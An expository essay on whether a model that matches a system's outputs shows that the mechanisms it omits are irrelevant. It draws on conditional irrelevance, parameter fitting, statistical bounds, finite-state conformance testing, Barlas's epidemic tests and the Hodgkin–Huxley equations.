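# When a model that matches a system's behavior shows that the details it omits do not matter

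## What it means to say that an omitted mechanism does not matter

A scientific model represents some parts of a system and leaves out the rest. A model of a nerve cell may track the voltage across the cell's membrane but omit the individual protein molecules that let current through. A model of a brain may include the wiring between cells but omit the hormones that reach them. When such a model reproduces the real system's behavior, its makers often conclude that whatever they left out makes no difference to that behavior. Neuroscientists reason this way when they decide how much biology a simulated brain needs, as do researchers who explain a large artificial neural network using a simpler one that gives the same answers. The inference is sometimes sound and sometimes not, and it is hard to judge largely because it is unclear exactly what "makes no difference" means.

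Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, uses a kettle to show how one level of description can do without another. The same example can show how a model's success may mislead us about which omitted details matter. Suppose someone models the kettle with the single rule that water boils when it reaches 100 °C, and the rule holds every morning for a year in a kitchen by the sea. The rule omits both the motions of the individual water molecules and the air pressure. Given the temperature, the molecular details do not matter, but the pressure does, since water boils at a lower temperature on top of Everest. The number of successful tests cannot reveal this difference, because it is the same for both omissions. But the tests covered an enormous variety of molecular states, because the molecules moved differently every morning, and very little variation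 in air pressure, which hardly changed at the coast.

Someone who reports that a model works without a certain mechanism may mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model's outputs agree with the system's on the tests that someone actually ran.
2. The outputs agree over a stated range of inputs and conditions, most of which nobody has tried.
3. Over that range, once the model's variables have fixed values, changing the omitted ones makes no difference to the behavior.
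4. The parts inside the model correspond to parts inside the system, and the behavior comes about by the same route in both.

The year of mornings shows that the kettle rule agrees with the tests. Whether it agrees over a wider range depends on the range, since the rule is true at sea level but not everywhere on Earth. Modelers have had names for many of these claims for decades. Miłkowski (2015) recounts in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler distinguished three kinds of validity in 1976: a model is replicatively valid if it generates the known output data from known inputs, predictively valid if it also agrees with new data, and structurally valid if its structure corresponds to the operations of the real system. Zeigler's scheme has no separate category for the irrelevance of what the model omits, which may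 be one reason why people move so easily from a good prediction to a claim about mechanism.

### Conditional irrelevance

The philosopher James Woodward supplied a definition for the missing rung. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, wanted to know how explanations in an upper-level science such as thermodynamics or psychology can do without the details underneath, and proposed the notion of conditional irrelevance. Let U stand for the variables that a model keeps, L for the omitted ones, and E for the behavior in question. Both U and L must be relevant to E taken by themselves, in the sense that some change to U alters E and some change to L alters E. But once U has a fixed value, no further change to L that is compatible with this value alters E. In symbols: for every value u of the model's variables, and for all omitted states l and l′ compatible with u,

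E(u, l) = E(u, l′).

The definition requires L to be relevant to begin with. The motions of the molecules are relevant to whether a kettle boils, since faster molecules make boiling more likely, but the temperature already captures everything about those motions that affects boiling. Without this requirement, it would count as a discovery that a variable does not matter even if nobody had ever suspected that it did. Woodward's later notes, *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), give the example of color in Newton's theory of gravity. Red and green masses fall alike, but no underlying theory ever gave a reason to expect otherwise, so the upper-level theory has no effect of color to account for.

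"Change" here means an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, as when an experimenter holds a cell's voltage at a chosen value instead of observing the values it takes on its own. An omitted variable that stays constant, or that only changes in step with U, will look irrelevant to someone who only observes the system.

Strict equality under all conditions is a lot to ask, and Woodward treats it as a limiting case. A more usable version names a range R and a tolerance ε:

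|E(u, l) − E(u, l′)| ≤ ε, for all (u, l) and (u, l′) in R.

This suits a behavior that comes in amounts, such as a voltage or a walking speed. When the behavior is a yes or no, the difference can only be 0 or 1, so the tolerance has to apply to how often a change in L flips the outcome. Robertson's version of the idea fits such cases and also systems that involve chance. Let A be the fact that the kettle boils, B the fact that its temperature is 100 °C, and b the exact state of its molecules. Then b is conditionally irrelevant if P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B). This means that someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about whether the kettle boils by learning the state of the molecules. The relation has three places, since A is independent of b only given B.

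Robertson's account also helps identify the exceptions that "approximately" conceals. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules, a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally at a steady speed. One can work out its later position from its current one without consulting the rest of the grid, until it runs into debris. A grid with debris in the glider's path is an instance of what physicists call a deviant microstate, an arrangement of the details that fits the upper-level description but breaks the upper-level rule. Adding a background condition, such as a clear path ahead, can often make the rule exact again. This repairs the claim by narrowing R, so the rule still doesn't cover a glider with debris in its path.

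The model's output, M(u), depends only on u because the model includes no other variables. If M(u) equals E(u, l) for every combination in R, then any two omitted states that occur with the same u in R yield the same behavior. If the match is only good to within ε, the two behaviors can differ by at most 2ε. A match therefore implies that the omitted variables are irrelevant, provided that the range of the match includes the variation in those variables. Usually it doesn't, or nobody knows whether it does, because people tend to state the range of a test as a list of inputs and leave the omitted variables at whatever values they had during the test.

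### A toy system with sixteen states

An artificial case shows the claims coming apart. A system has two internal variables, L1 and L2, and each can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A modeler keeps only their sum, U, and proposes that the system outputs 1 when U is at least 4 and otherwise 0. The real system follows this rule with one exception: whenever L1 equals 3, it outputs 0. These are its outputs, with the model's in brackets where the two differ:

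| | L2 = 0 | L2 = 1 | L2 = 2 | L2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L1 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 = 3 | 0 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |

If the tests include only the 12 states with L1 at most 2, the model is right in all of them. Over this range, the claim that the omitted mechanism does not matter is strictly true. For example, a sum of 4 can come from 1 and 3 or from 2 and 2, and the output is 1 either way. A modeler who says that only the sum matters is correct, as long as they state the range.

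A high overall rate of agreement can hide errors that all fall in the cases of interest. Across all 16 states, the sum-based model is right in 13, or 81%, but a model that always outputs 0 does equally well. The sum-based model's three errors all occur among the six states in which it outputs 1, so it is wrong in half of those.

The three errors also have different causes. When the sum is 4 or 5, some states yield 1 and others 0, so the omitted detail matters given the sum, and no rule that uses only the sum could get all of them right. When the sum is 6, the only possible state is 3 and 3, so the omitted detail cannot matter and the error comes from the modeler's rule. Correcting that rule raises the score to 14, the most that any model built on U alone can reach. A model can therefore match poorly because its rule is wrong, even if its variables are good, and it takes further work to show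 that the omitted mechanism is responsible.

Here that takes a single intervention. L1 and L2 both start at 2, where the output is 1, and the intervention sets L1 to 3 and L2 to 1. The sum is still 4, but the output falls to 0. L2 has to fall to compensate, because raising L1 alone would also change the sum and so test two things at once. If L1 reaches 3 only in rare circumstances, such as under a drug, an observer could watch the undisturbed system for years and never see the exception.

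Even where the sum does screen off the details, the system need not contain a sum. With L1 again restricted to at most 2, two different machines could give the same outputs across the whole range. One adds L1 to L2 and compares the result with 4. The other has a stored list of the three combinations that call for an output of 1. Conditional irrelevance holds for both, but only the adding machine has a part that corresponds to U. Telling them apart requires looking inside, with a rule for which internal states count as which values of U. The theory of causal abstraction makes such mappings between levels precise.

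### Which behavior, and how much irrelevance

Philosophers have often defended the independence of the higher-level sciences by appealing to multiple realizability, the idea that different underlying states can produce the same upper-level state. Pain, on this view, could occur in a human brain and also in a quite different kind of brain. Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition, because it requires that every variation compatible with the upper-level state leave the behavior unchanged. In the toy system, a sum of 4 has three realizations. Two of them behave alike, which is enough for multiple realizability, but the one with L1 at 3 behaves differently, so irrelevance fails. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* imagines that everyday psychology, with its beliefs and desires, held true of human brains only when their wiring and chemistry were in one very special condition, and of silicon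 Martian brains only in some equally special condition of their own. Psychology would then have two realizations but almost no independence, since any small disturbance in either kind of brain would make it fail.

It also requires specifying the behavior in question. If any rock heavier than 5 kilograms breaks a given window, then once we know that a rock exceeds that threshold, its exact mass is irrelevant to whether the glass breaks, though it may still affect the pattern of the cracks. The same notes discuss experiments in which surgery on ferrets redirected visual signals to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see with it, and they did as well as ordinary ferrets on some visual tasks but differed from them on certain fine discriminations. Whether the original visual tissue "matters for vision" therefore depends on the task.

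Miłkowski applies the same requirement to large brain simulations. In his judgment, Blue Brain, a very detailed model of a small column of rat cortex, had no clear phenomenon to explain, so there was no standard for judging whether a detail was missing or superfluous. Spaun, a model of 2.5 million much simpler neurons, had eight stated tasks, including copying handwritten digits and recalling lists, and its makers could defend leaving out molecular detail by pointing to those tasks. Miłkowski thinks that showing the mechanism is right requires evidence about its parts and operations as well as success at the tasks. Some object that letting the modeler choose the behavior first makes the claim of irrelevance circular.

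Irrelevance comes in degrees. A mechanism may be irrelevant for most of the omitted states but not all, or only within a certain range. Some of its details may also matter when most do not. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have the same form for water and oil, although the two have quite different molecules. But the equations include viscosity, whose value depends on the molecules, so a little of the molecular detail still affects the model through a parameter. An engineer who measures viscosity separately knows what that parameter represents. It is less clear what a parameter represents when the modeler adjusts it until the outputs agree.

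### How fitted parameters absorb an omitted mechanism

*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives a simple example of a machine that turns effort x into work y. Without friction, y would equal 0.65x, but friction and similar losses reduce it to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). A modeler who leaves friction out fits y = βx to data. With unlimited data on efforts between 0.1 and 2, the fitted value of β is 0.605. It is 0.565 for efforts from 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. None of these is the machine's true frictionless rate of 0.65, because each fitted slope includes the average effect of friction over the range tested.

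The fit is nevertheless good. At an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work and the model fitted on the lowest range predicts 1.21, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. But this doesn't show that friction is irrelevant. At an effort of 6, the same model predicts 3.63 and the machine does 3.00. And if a mechanic removed the friction, the machine's work at an effort of 2 would rise to 1.30, while the model, which has no variable for friction, would still predict 1.21. More data from the old range would not help. With 91 observations on efforts from 2 to 6, O'Hagan's estimate of 0.528 is wrong, yet its uncertainty is only 0.007.

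Realistic models do this too, and it is harder to notice when there are many parameters. In *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) took one published model of a human heart-muscle cell as the truth and generated data from it. They then fitted a different published model to these data by adjusting the strengths of eight ionic currents, the flows of charged particles that produce the cell's electrical pulse. The fit to five pulses at one per second was excellent. The fitted model also passed a held-out test of a kind common in that field, very accurately predicting pulses at two per second that had not been used in the fitting. They then simulated a drug that blocks 75% of one potassium current. The pulse became modestly longer in the true model, but in the fitted model the cell never returned to its resting voltage.

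None of the fitted current strengths was close to its true value, and two were at the lower limit of the search. When Lei and colleagues fitted the correct equations to the same data, they recovered the true strengths almost exactly, so the data were informative enough and the errors came from the equations. Unlike in O'Hagan's case, the fitted model left no current out. It described the timing of five currents somewhat differently, and only one of those differences looked large, so the result is evidence about misdescribed mechanisms more than absent ones. Still, the parameters compensated in the same way, and it would be odd if leaving currents out caused less error in the fitted strengths than describing them slightly wrongly.

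Adjusting a model's parameters can compensate for an omitted mechanism under some conditions but fail over a wide enough set of them. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, studied a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors. The model had fit real measurements reasonably well and correctly predicted the results of new experiments. It uses a standard shortcut formula for each enzyme reaction, which omits the short-lived complex that an enzyme forms with the molecule it acts on. White and colleagues built a 70-parameter version that includes these complexes and used it as a stand-in for the real system. They chose its parameters so that the shortcut would cause an error of no more than 10% in any one reaction. They then simulated five further experiments, which other researchers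 had selected because together they should determine all 48 parameters.

The smaller model could not fit the new data. Its summed squared error, in units of the noise, was never below 96,000, whereas noise alone would have produced about 7,000. The complexes had been irrelevant to the original measurements, or close enough that the parameters could make up for their absence, but they became relevant when the conditions changed. As White and colleagues put it, which mechanisms are relevant varies among experiments. This too is a comparison of one simulation with another, so it is little guide to how often the same thing happens with real cells. But it shows that a model can legitimately succeed on one set of experiments and lack a mechanism needed for the next, even when each of its approximations looks harmless on its own.

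### Simulation and emulation

People who hope to build working computer models of whole brains distinguish simulation from emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt this distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who drew it in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An emulation must also reproduce those causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". In the terms used above, an emulation needs the correspondence of parts as well as the match between outputs.

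They illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, so many different internal mechanisms are compatible with the same text.

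An emulation also omits mechanisms, because it reproduces them only at a chosen level. One built from neurons and synapses leaves out most of the chemistry inside each cell, and calling it an emulation does not show that the chemistry is conditionally irrelevant. Zanichelli and colleagues set a threshold for what a model must contain to count as a "minimal brain emulation", but they note that reaching it implies nothing about faithfulness, meaning how well the model's predictions match the biological brain. They also do not claim to know the right level. They list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons and the diffusion of signaling molecules among the things that may or may not prove necessary. They regard the question as strictly empirical and propose to settle it first in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers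 can hope to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal.

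## What agreement on tested behaviors can establish by itself

Suppose a researcher can choose a system's inputs and compare its outputs with a model's, but has no other evidence about the system. Researchers usually have more evidence than this, but the simpler case has exact answers. The researcher can use statistics to put an upper bound on how often the model is wrong on inputs like the tested ones. Methods from the theory of computation can rule out errors on every possible input, but only if the researcher already knows something about the system's size.

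### A thousand matches and no mismatch

Let p be the probability that the model and the system disagree on an input drawn at random from some source. If the draws are independent, the chance that n tests in a row all match is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the smaller this chance. The largest p for which an unbroken run of matches would still happen 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

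The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the solution is close to 3/n. For n = 1,000, the approximation gives 0.3% and the exact formula gives 0.299%. After a thousand matches and no mismatches, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a thousand tests would all match less than one time in twenty.

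Medical statisticians use the same formula to bound the rate of a side effect that nobody in a trial has suffered. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain starting dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the upper limit on the rate with the treatment is 28% at 90% confidence, only slightly below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because nobody was harmed in a small trial. A short run of matches is equally weak evidence that a model is exact.

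Ruling out rare mismatches takes many tests. To show that a model errs less than once in a million inputs, a researcher needs about three million matches in a row. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* applies this arithmetic to a search for RNA sequences that occur in liver tumors but not in healthy tissue. Such searches often accept a sequence because it is missing from a set of normal samples. But a small set of samples will probably miss a rare sequence even if healthy tissue contains it. When the analysis accounted for this, the number of candidates with adequate evidence of absence from healthy tissue fell from 981 to 8 under one of its criteria.

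The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If a second source makes no input more than c times as likely as the test source did, its mismatch rate is at most c times as high, so the bound becomes about 3c/n. With a thousand matches and c = 100, the bound is 30%. Once c reaches about 334, the bound passes 100% and rules nothing out. For inputs that the test source never produces, there is no bound, and the model could be wrong on all of them. The same is true under conditions that were absent from the tests, such as a different air pressure around a kettle.

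A test without mismatches is also weaker evidence if the modeler used the result to help choose the model. Suppose twenty candidate models each have a true mismatch rate of 0.3%, and each is tested on its own thousand fresh inputs. Each has about a 5% chance of passing without a mismatch, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. A modeler who reports only the model that passed needs to test it on another thousand inputs, which played no part in the choice, before the bound applies.

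### Machines with a known number of states

Many systems have memory, so their response to an input depends on what came before. A finite-state machine is the simplest mathematical model of such a system. At any moment it is in one of a finite number of states, and each input produces an output and causes a transition to a next state, possibly the same one. A turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. Pushing the bar of a locked turnstile does nothing, but a coin unlocks it, and the next push lets someone through and locks it again. Even this small machine has infinitely many possible input sequences, so nobody can test them all.

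In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what someone could learn about such a machine by experimenting on it from outside. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Moore showed that if two states of a machine with n states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs produces different outputs from them. Suppose we group the states that respond alike to every single input, then split the groups according to their responses to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will, so every round before that adds at least one group. The first round makes at least two groups if any states differ, and there can't be more than n groups, so the splitting ends by round n − 1.

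This helps only if the experimenter knows n. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite set of tests can establish equivalence without some assumption about the system. If the longest test has N inputs, some machine matches the model for the first N inputs and differs afterward.

If the number of states is limited, however, a finite set of tests is enough. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, and M. P. Vasilevskii independently found a general way to construct one, now known as the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate it with a machine that reads a string of a's and b's and answers yes if the second-to-last letter was an a. The machine needs four states because it has to remember whether each of the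 last two letters was an a. The method starts with a short string for reaching each state and a set of probes that tells the states apart. Two probes are enough here, the current answer and the answer after one more a.

| String leading to the state | Answer now | Answer after one more a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| ab | yes | no |
| aa | yes | yes |

The tests are all the strings made of one of these four, then at most one arbitrary letter, then a probe. After removing duplicates, there are 14 tests, none longer than four letters. If an unknown machine with at most four states gives the right answer to all 14, it gives the right answer to strings of every length.

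The four strings in the table bring the unknown machine to states that respond differently to the probes, so these are four different states. The machine has at most four, so there are no others. Adding one letter and then the probes to each string shows which of the four states that letter leads to. The tests therefore determine every transition, and so the machine's answer to every string.

Besides a limit on the number of states, the result requires a reliable way to return the machine to its starting state before each test, and the machine must not change during testing. The classic version also assumes that the same input sequence always produces the same outputs, although Kocsis and colleagues extend the method to some machines that violate this assumption. Software can often meet these conditions, but an animal that learns from each trial cannot literally meet them.

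Leaving out the probes at the end of each test is risky, because a machine can produce the right output and still move to the wrong state. The mistake will then show only in its response to some later input. Chow applied the method by hand to a process control system with five states and four inputs. The 48 test sequences uncovered a subtle error that other tests could have missed even if they had exercised every transition, or every pair of consecutive transitions. A modeler who checks each of an animal's known behaviors once could miss the same kind of error, because the model may perform each behavior correctly but end up in the wrong state for the next.

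### The lock that never seems to open

A combination lock shows why the limit on the number of states is needed. The lock has a four-digit code and five states: no correct digits so far, one, two, three, and open. A wrong digit sends it back to the start. Someone who has never seen it open proposes a model with a single state, in which the lock stays shut whatever anyone enters. If the lock really had only one state, ten tests, one for each digit, would prove the model right. The real lock also stays shut in all ten tests, and it may stay shut for 9,999 of the 10,000 possible codes, but the model is still wrong because the remaining code opens it.

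If the tester knew there might be five states, the W-method would find the right code, but only because its tests would then include every code. No method can avoid having to test them all. With d possible inputs and n states, there can be d^(n − 1) combinations to try, a count Yannakakis credits to Moore.

A tester who tries a thousand random codes on the lock will probably find no mismatch with the model, and will conclude that the model is wrong for less than 0.3% of random codes. This statistical bound is correct, because the model is wrong for 0.01% of them. But the lock's owner enters the right code every morning, and the model is wrong about that code every time.

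A small limit on the number of states is hard to defend when we don't know how a system is built. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable inside a system may double the number of its states, and that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states beyond those in the model. In the example with a's and b's, allowing for one extra state raises the number of tests from 14 to 29, and allowing for two raises it to 59. Ten omitted yes-or-no variables could turn the four states into 4,096, and the number of tests would then have more than 1,200 digits. A modeler who leaves out a mechanism usually leaves out at least a few such variables, so the theorem is of little help in the cases where the modeler would most like to use it.

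Their own proposal replaces the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state of the real system lies within k inputs of some state that the tester's standard sequences reach. One model of an internet server, which other researchers obtained by experimenting on the server from outside, has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the guarantee for this model covers systems with as many as 9,309 states. The W-method's tests already provide this wider guarantee, although nobody had proved it before.

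This is an improvement, and the new assumption is easier to think about. For example, someone can ask whether a brain has conditions that arise only after days of hunger, which an hour-long experiment would not reach. But if k = 2, the tests still miss the lock's open state, which is four digits from the start. The tester must base either assumption on knowledge of the system that the matching outputs did not supply.

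### The coarsest description that keeps the behavior

The same theory gives an exact meaning to the behaviorally relevant level, the coarsest description of a system that still determines a stated set of behaviors. Merging all the equivalent states of a finite-state machine produces a machine that behaves exactly like the original and has no two equivalent states. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, call this the minimized machine and note that it is unique up to isomorphism, meaning that correct merging always produces the same machine, apart from the names of the states.

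The smallest machine is unique because the system's behavior determines which histories need separate states, regardless of how someone chose to describe the system. In the earlier example, the machine must answer yes after ab and no after bb, so any correct machine has to be in different states after these two strings. After b and abb, the correct answers are the same now and will remain the same whatever letters follow. A machine may use separate states for these two histories, but the smallest machine uses one state for both. A program that stores the last ten letters has 1,024 possible memories once its storage is full, and these reduce to the same four states.

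So once someone has settled what counts as an input and an output, the behaviorally relevant level is a fact about the system. A modeler can choose which behaviors to study, but not which internal differences those behaviors depend on. This is one possible reply to the charge that claims of irrelevance are circular. If the machine also had a button that made it report whether the third-to-last letter was an a, it would need eight states instead of four, and a four-state model would omit a difference that affects its output.

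The coarsest description is guaranteed to be unique only if the match is exact. Suppose three states differ only in the voltage they produce, which is 0, 1 and 2 millivolts, and the modeler ignores differences of up to 1 millivolt. The modeler can merge the first two states or the last two, but not all three, because the first and third differ by 2 millivolts. Neither choice is better. Models of neurons and brains nearly always involve a tolerance like this, so they may have several equally good coarsest descriptions. The theorem is probably better evidence that the idea of a behaviorally relevant level makes sense than that every real system has exactly one.

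### Same behavior, different machinery

Even a complete guarantee of equivalence does not determine the system's physical mechanism. If the unknown machine has no more states than the minimal model and passes the W-method's tests, its states and transitions correspond one to one with the model's. This does not show that the parts inside the model match the parts inside the system, because a state is a condition of the whole machine, and different parts can produce the same conditions.

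An engineer could build the machine that reads a's and b's from two switches, each storing one of the last two letters, or from a single dial with four positions. Both devices would have the same four states and the same transitions between them, so they would respond identically to every string of letters. But flipping one switch changes the memory of only one letter, while moving the dial by one position may change both. Predicting what happens when a part breaks, or when a drug acts on it, therefore requires evidence about which device is inside.

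An experimenter can sometimes obtain such evidence without opening the device by trying new kinds of input. If the switches are magnetic and the dial is not, holding a magnet to the case will tell the two devices apart. In the theory's terms, the magnet is a new input, and the devices are equivalent over the old inputs but not over the expanded set. Much of the skill in testing models is finding inputs like this, which ordinary tests leave out but which can reveal differences in the omitted mechanism.

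### Wrong models with the right outputs

*Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* (Barlas, 1989) shows how much difference such inputs can make, through an experiment in which Barlas knew the right answer. He simulated an imaginary epidemic and treated the simulation as the real world. People in it move from susceptible to infected, then become contagious, then recognizably ill, then immune, and after a time susceptible again. This cycle makes the number of ill people rise and fall about every 32 months. Births also make the whole population grow, so the waves follow a rising trend. The recognizably ill have no children, which turns out to matter.

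Barlas then built three models of this system, each deliberately wrong in a different way. The first replaces births and deaths with a steady inflow of about 23 people a month. The second makes immunity permanent, which removes the cycle that actually causes the waves. He adjusted the rate of population growth and other parameters until waves appeared anyway. The third makes many smaller, routine simplifications. It leaves out some stages of the disease, combines delays, and does not distinguish the recognizably ill from other contagious people.

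All three models reproduced the number of ill people closely enough to pass the usual comparisons of period, amplitude and trend. The first model matched the "real" epidemic about as well as Barlas's rerun of that epidemic with different random noise did, which is the closest match anyone could reasonably require in a comparison of ordinary outputs.

He then ran three more tests on each model. In the extreme-condition test, he set the average recovery time to 1,000,000, so that practically nobody recovered. In the sensitivity test, he changed a parameter moderately and checked whether the model reacted as strongly as the real system. In the last test, he modified the system itself, for example by stopping population growth or making immunity permanent, and checked whether the same modification had the same effect on the model.

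| | Ordinary outputs | Almost no recovery | Sensitivity | Modified system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: steady inflow instead of births | passes | fails | passes | small discrepancy |
| Model 2: permanent immunity | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Model 3: many small simplifications | passes | fails | fails | passes, with minor problems |

None of the models matched the real system under the extreme condition. In the real system, the number of ill people rose sharply and then declined steadily, because most of the population was ill and having no children while deaths continued. In the first model the number also rose sharply, but it then kept rising in long, mild waves, because the inflow of 23 people a month did not depend on how many were ill. That constant inflow had been an adequate substitute for births under ordinary conditions. The second model kept producing waves much like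 its usual ones, and in the third the number only grew.

The other tests gave more varied results. Halving the fertility rate made the real trend less steep without changing the pattern of waves, but in the second model it lengthened the time between waves from 35 months to 60. That model did even worse when population growth was stopped. The real epidemic continued to rise and fall around a constant level, while the model produced a single outbreak and then nothing, because population growth had been causing its waves. The modeler could tell from this roughly where the fault was, which is seldom possible from a poor score on ordinary data.

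The first model, however, passed the sensitivity test even though it omitted a set of mechanisms. When Barlas made immunity permanent, the model also reproduced the resulting pattern of separate outbreaks, except that they came at constant intervals in the model and at ever shorter intervals in the real system. He thought whether this difference disqualified the model depended on its purpose. A test under unusual conditions can therefore fail to reveal an omission, just as an ordinary test can, if the conditions do not involve the omitted mechanism.

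The extreme-condition test caught all three flaws, but this does not show how often such tests succeed, because the system was a single artificial one, its author selected the flaws, and the same condition happened to be relevant to all of them. Barlas also had an advantage that most modelers lack, since he could run his "real" epidemic with recovery switched off. An analyst of an actual epidemic would have to work out what should happen from theory, expert opinion and published data, and could easily make the same mistake there as in the model.

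## A single neuron: the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and a deep network that copies a cortical cell

Physiologists can hold a variable in some real nerve cells at an unnatural value and record how the rest of the system responds, which Barlas could do only with his artificial epidemic. The classic case is the giant axon of the squid. An axon is the fiber along which a nerve cell sends impulses, which are brief swings of about 100 millivolts in the voltage across the cell's membrane. The squid's giant axon can be nearly half a millimeter across, wide enough for an experimenter to run an electrode down the inside. In a method called the voltage clamp, the experimenter supplies whatever current will keep the membrane at a chosen voltage and records how that current changes.

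Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, used such records to work out how the impulse arises. Nobody yet knew what the membrane consisted of or how thick it was, so their model had to omit the molecules that let ions (charged particles) through it. A much later model, a deep neural network that imitates a cell from the cortex, was trained on a simulation built from equations of the same general kind as theirs. It omits the ion currents in addition to what those equations already leave out.

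### From clamped currents to a traveling impulse

The main equation adds up the currents that cross a square centimeter of membrane:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_L (V − V_L)

I is the total current and V is the voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor with capacitance C. The other three are the currents carried by potassium ions, sodium ions, and all other ions, which Hodgkin and Huxley grouped together as a leak. Each is a conductance multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current stops. The leak conductance g_L is constant. g_K and g_Na are the maximum potassium and sodium conductances, and the gating variables n, m and h, which lie between 0 and 1, determine what fraction of each maximum is available at a given moment.

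The rule for n is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where α and β are rates that depend only on the present voltage. The variables m and h follow the same rule with rates of their own. Clay (2005), in *Axonal excitability revisited*, gives the potassium rates in a form equivalent to

α = 0.01(V + 50) / (1 − e^(−(V + 50)/10)) and β = 0.125 e^(−(V + 60)/80),

per millisecond, with V in millivolts and a resting voltage of −60.

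Suppose an experimenter suddenly raises the membrane potential from rest to 0 millivolts and holds it there. At rest, n is 0.32, so n⁴ is 0.01 and the potassium conductance is 1% of its maximum. At 0 millivolts, n rises toward 0.90 and the conductance toward 64%. After half a millisecond, n has risen a quarter of the way, but the conductance is still only about 4%. The fourth power produces the slow start seen in the recordings, which is why Hodgkin and Huxley chose it. A fifth or sixth power might have fit better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the added complexity.

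They also offered a physical picture as an illustration, but said it was unlikely to be correct. Perhaps potassium ions can cross only where four charged particles have moved into the right position, and n is the proportion of particles that are there. Sodium might need three such particles and the absence of another kind that blocks the way.

Hodgkin and Huxley got the membrane's constants from voltage-clamp records, in which the voltage is held fixed. They then let the voltage vary and calculated the membrane's response. For a traveling impulse, the equation contains the speed as an unknown, so they had to guess it. The calculated voltage goes toward plus or minus infinity unless the guess is right, in which case it returns to rest after the impulse. For one fiber, whose radius, internal resistance and capacity they had measured separately, the calculated speed was 18.8 meters per second,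 11% below the measured 21.2.

The calculated impulse had about the right shape, although its peak was somewhat too sharp. The calculation also gave the right refractory period, the short time after an impulse when the membrane responds weakly or not at all to a new stimulus. The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts above rest, and the observed threshold was about 8. In each impulse, the model exchanged too much potassium between the inside and outside of the axon. A voltage recording doesn't show this exchange, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for the error.

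These were demanding held-out tests. Hodgkin and Huxley did not adjust their equations to fit the impulse, and they noted that doing so would have been extremely difficult because they usually couldn't tell in advance how changing one equation would affect the solution. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their heart-cell model to pulses at one rate and tested it on pulses at another.

### What follows about the omitted molecules

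The molecules in the membrane affect the voltage through the currents they let pass. In the equations, these currents depend only on V, n, m and h. The claim of conditional irrelevance is therefore that, given the values of these four variables, nothing else about the molecules alters the impulse. This claim could have been false if, for example, the conductances had also depended on the current itself or on how fast the voltage was changing.

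Hodgkin and Huxley had direct evidence about the current. When they held the voltage fixed and lowered the sodium concentration outside the axon, the sodium current could reverse direction but still seemed to follow the same time course. The evidence about the voltage's rate of change comes from the impulse. The voltage changes very quickly during an impulse and hardly at all during a clamp, so a strong dependence on that rate would probably have made the prediction inaccurate.

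Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" involving particles that they had tentatively had in mind, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, in response to voltage, are enough to explain the impulse and the related phenomena. They claimed that the outputs matched, but not that the variables corresponded to parts of the membrane.

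The voltage-clamp records could still rule mechanisms out. Hodgkin and Huxley had started from the theory that a negatively charged carrier molecule takes sodium across the membrane. The theory predicted the early sodium current at different voltages reasonably well, but it also implied that a large outward current should come before any inward one, and the records showed none. They gave up that version of the theory because a prediction specific to it failed, even though it had matched the more general curve of current against voltage.

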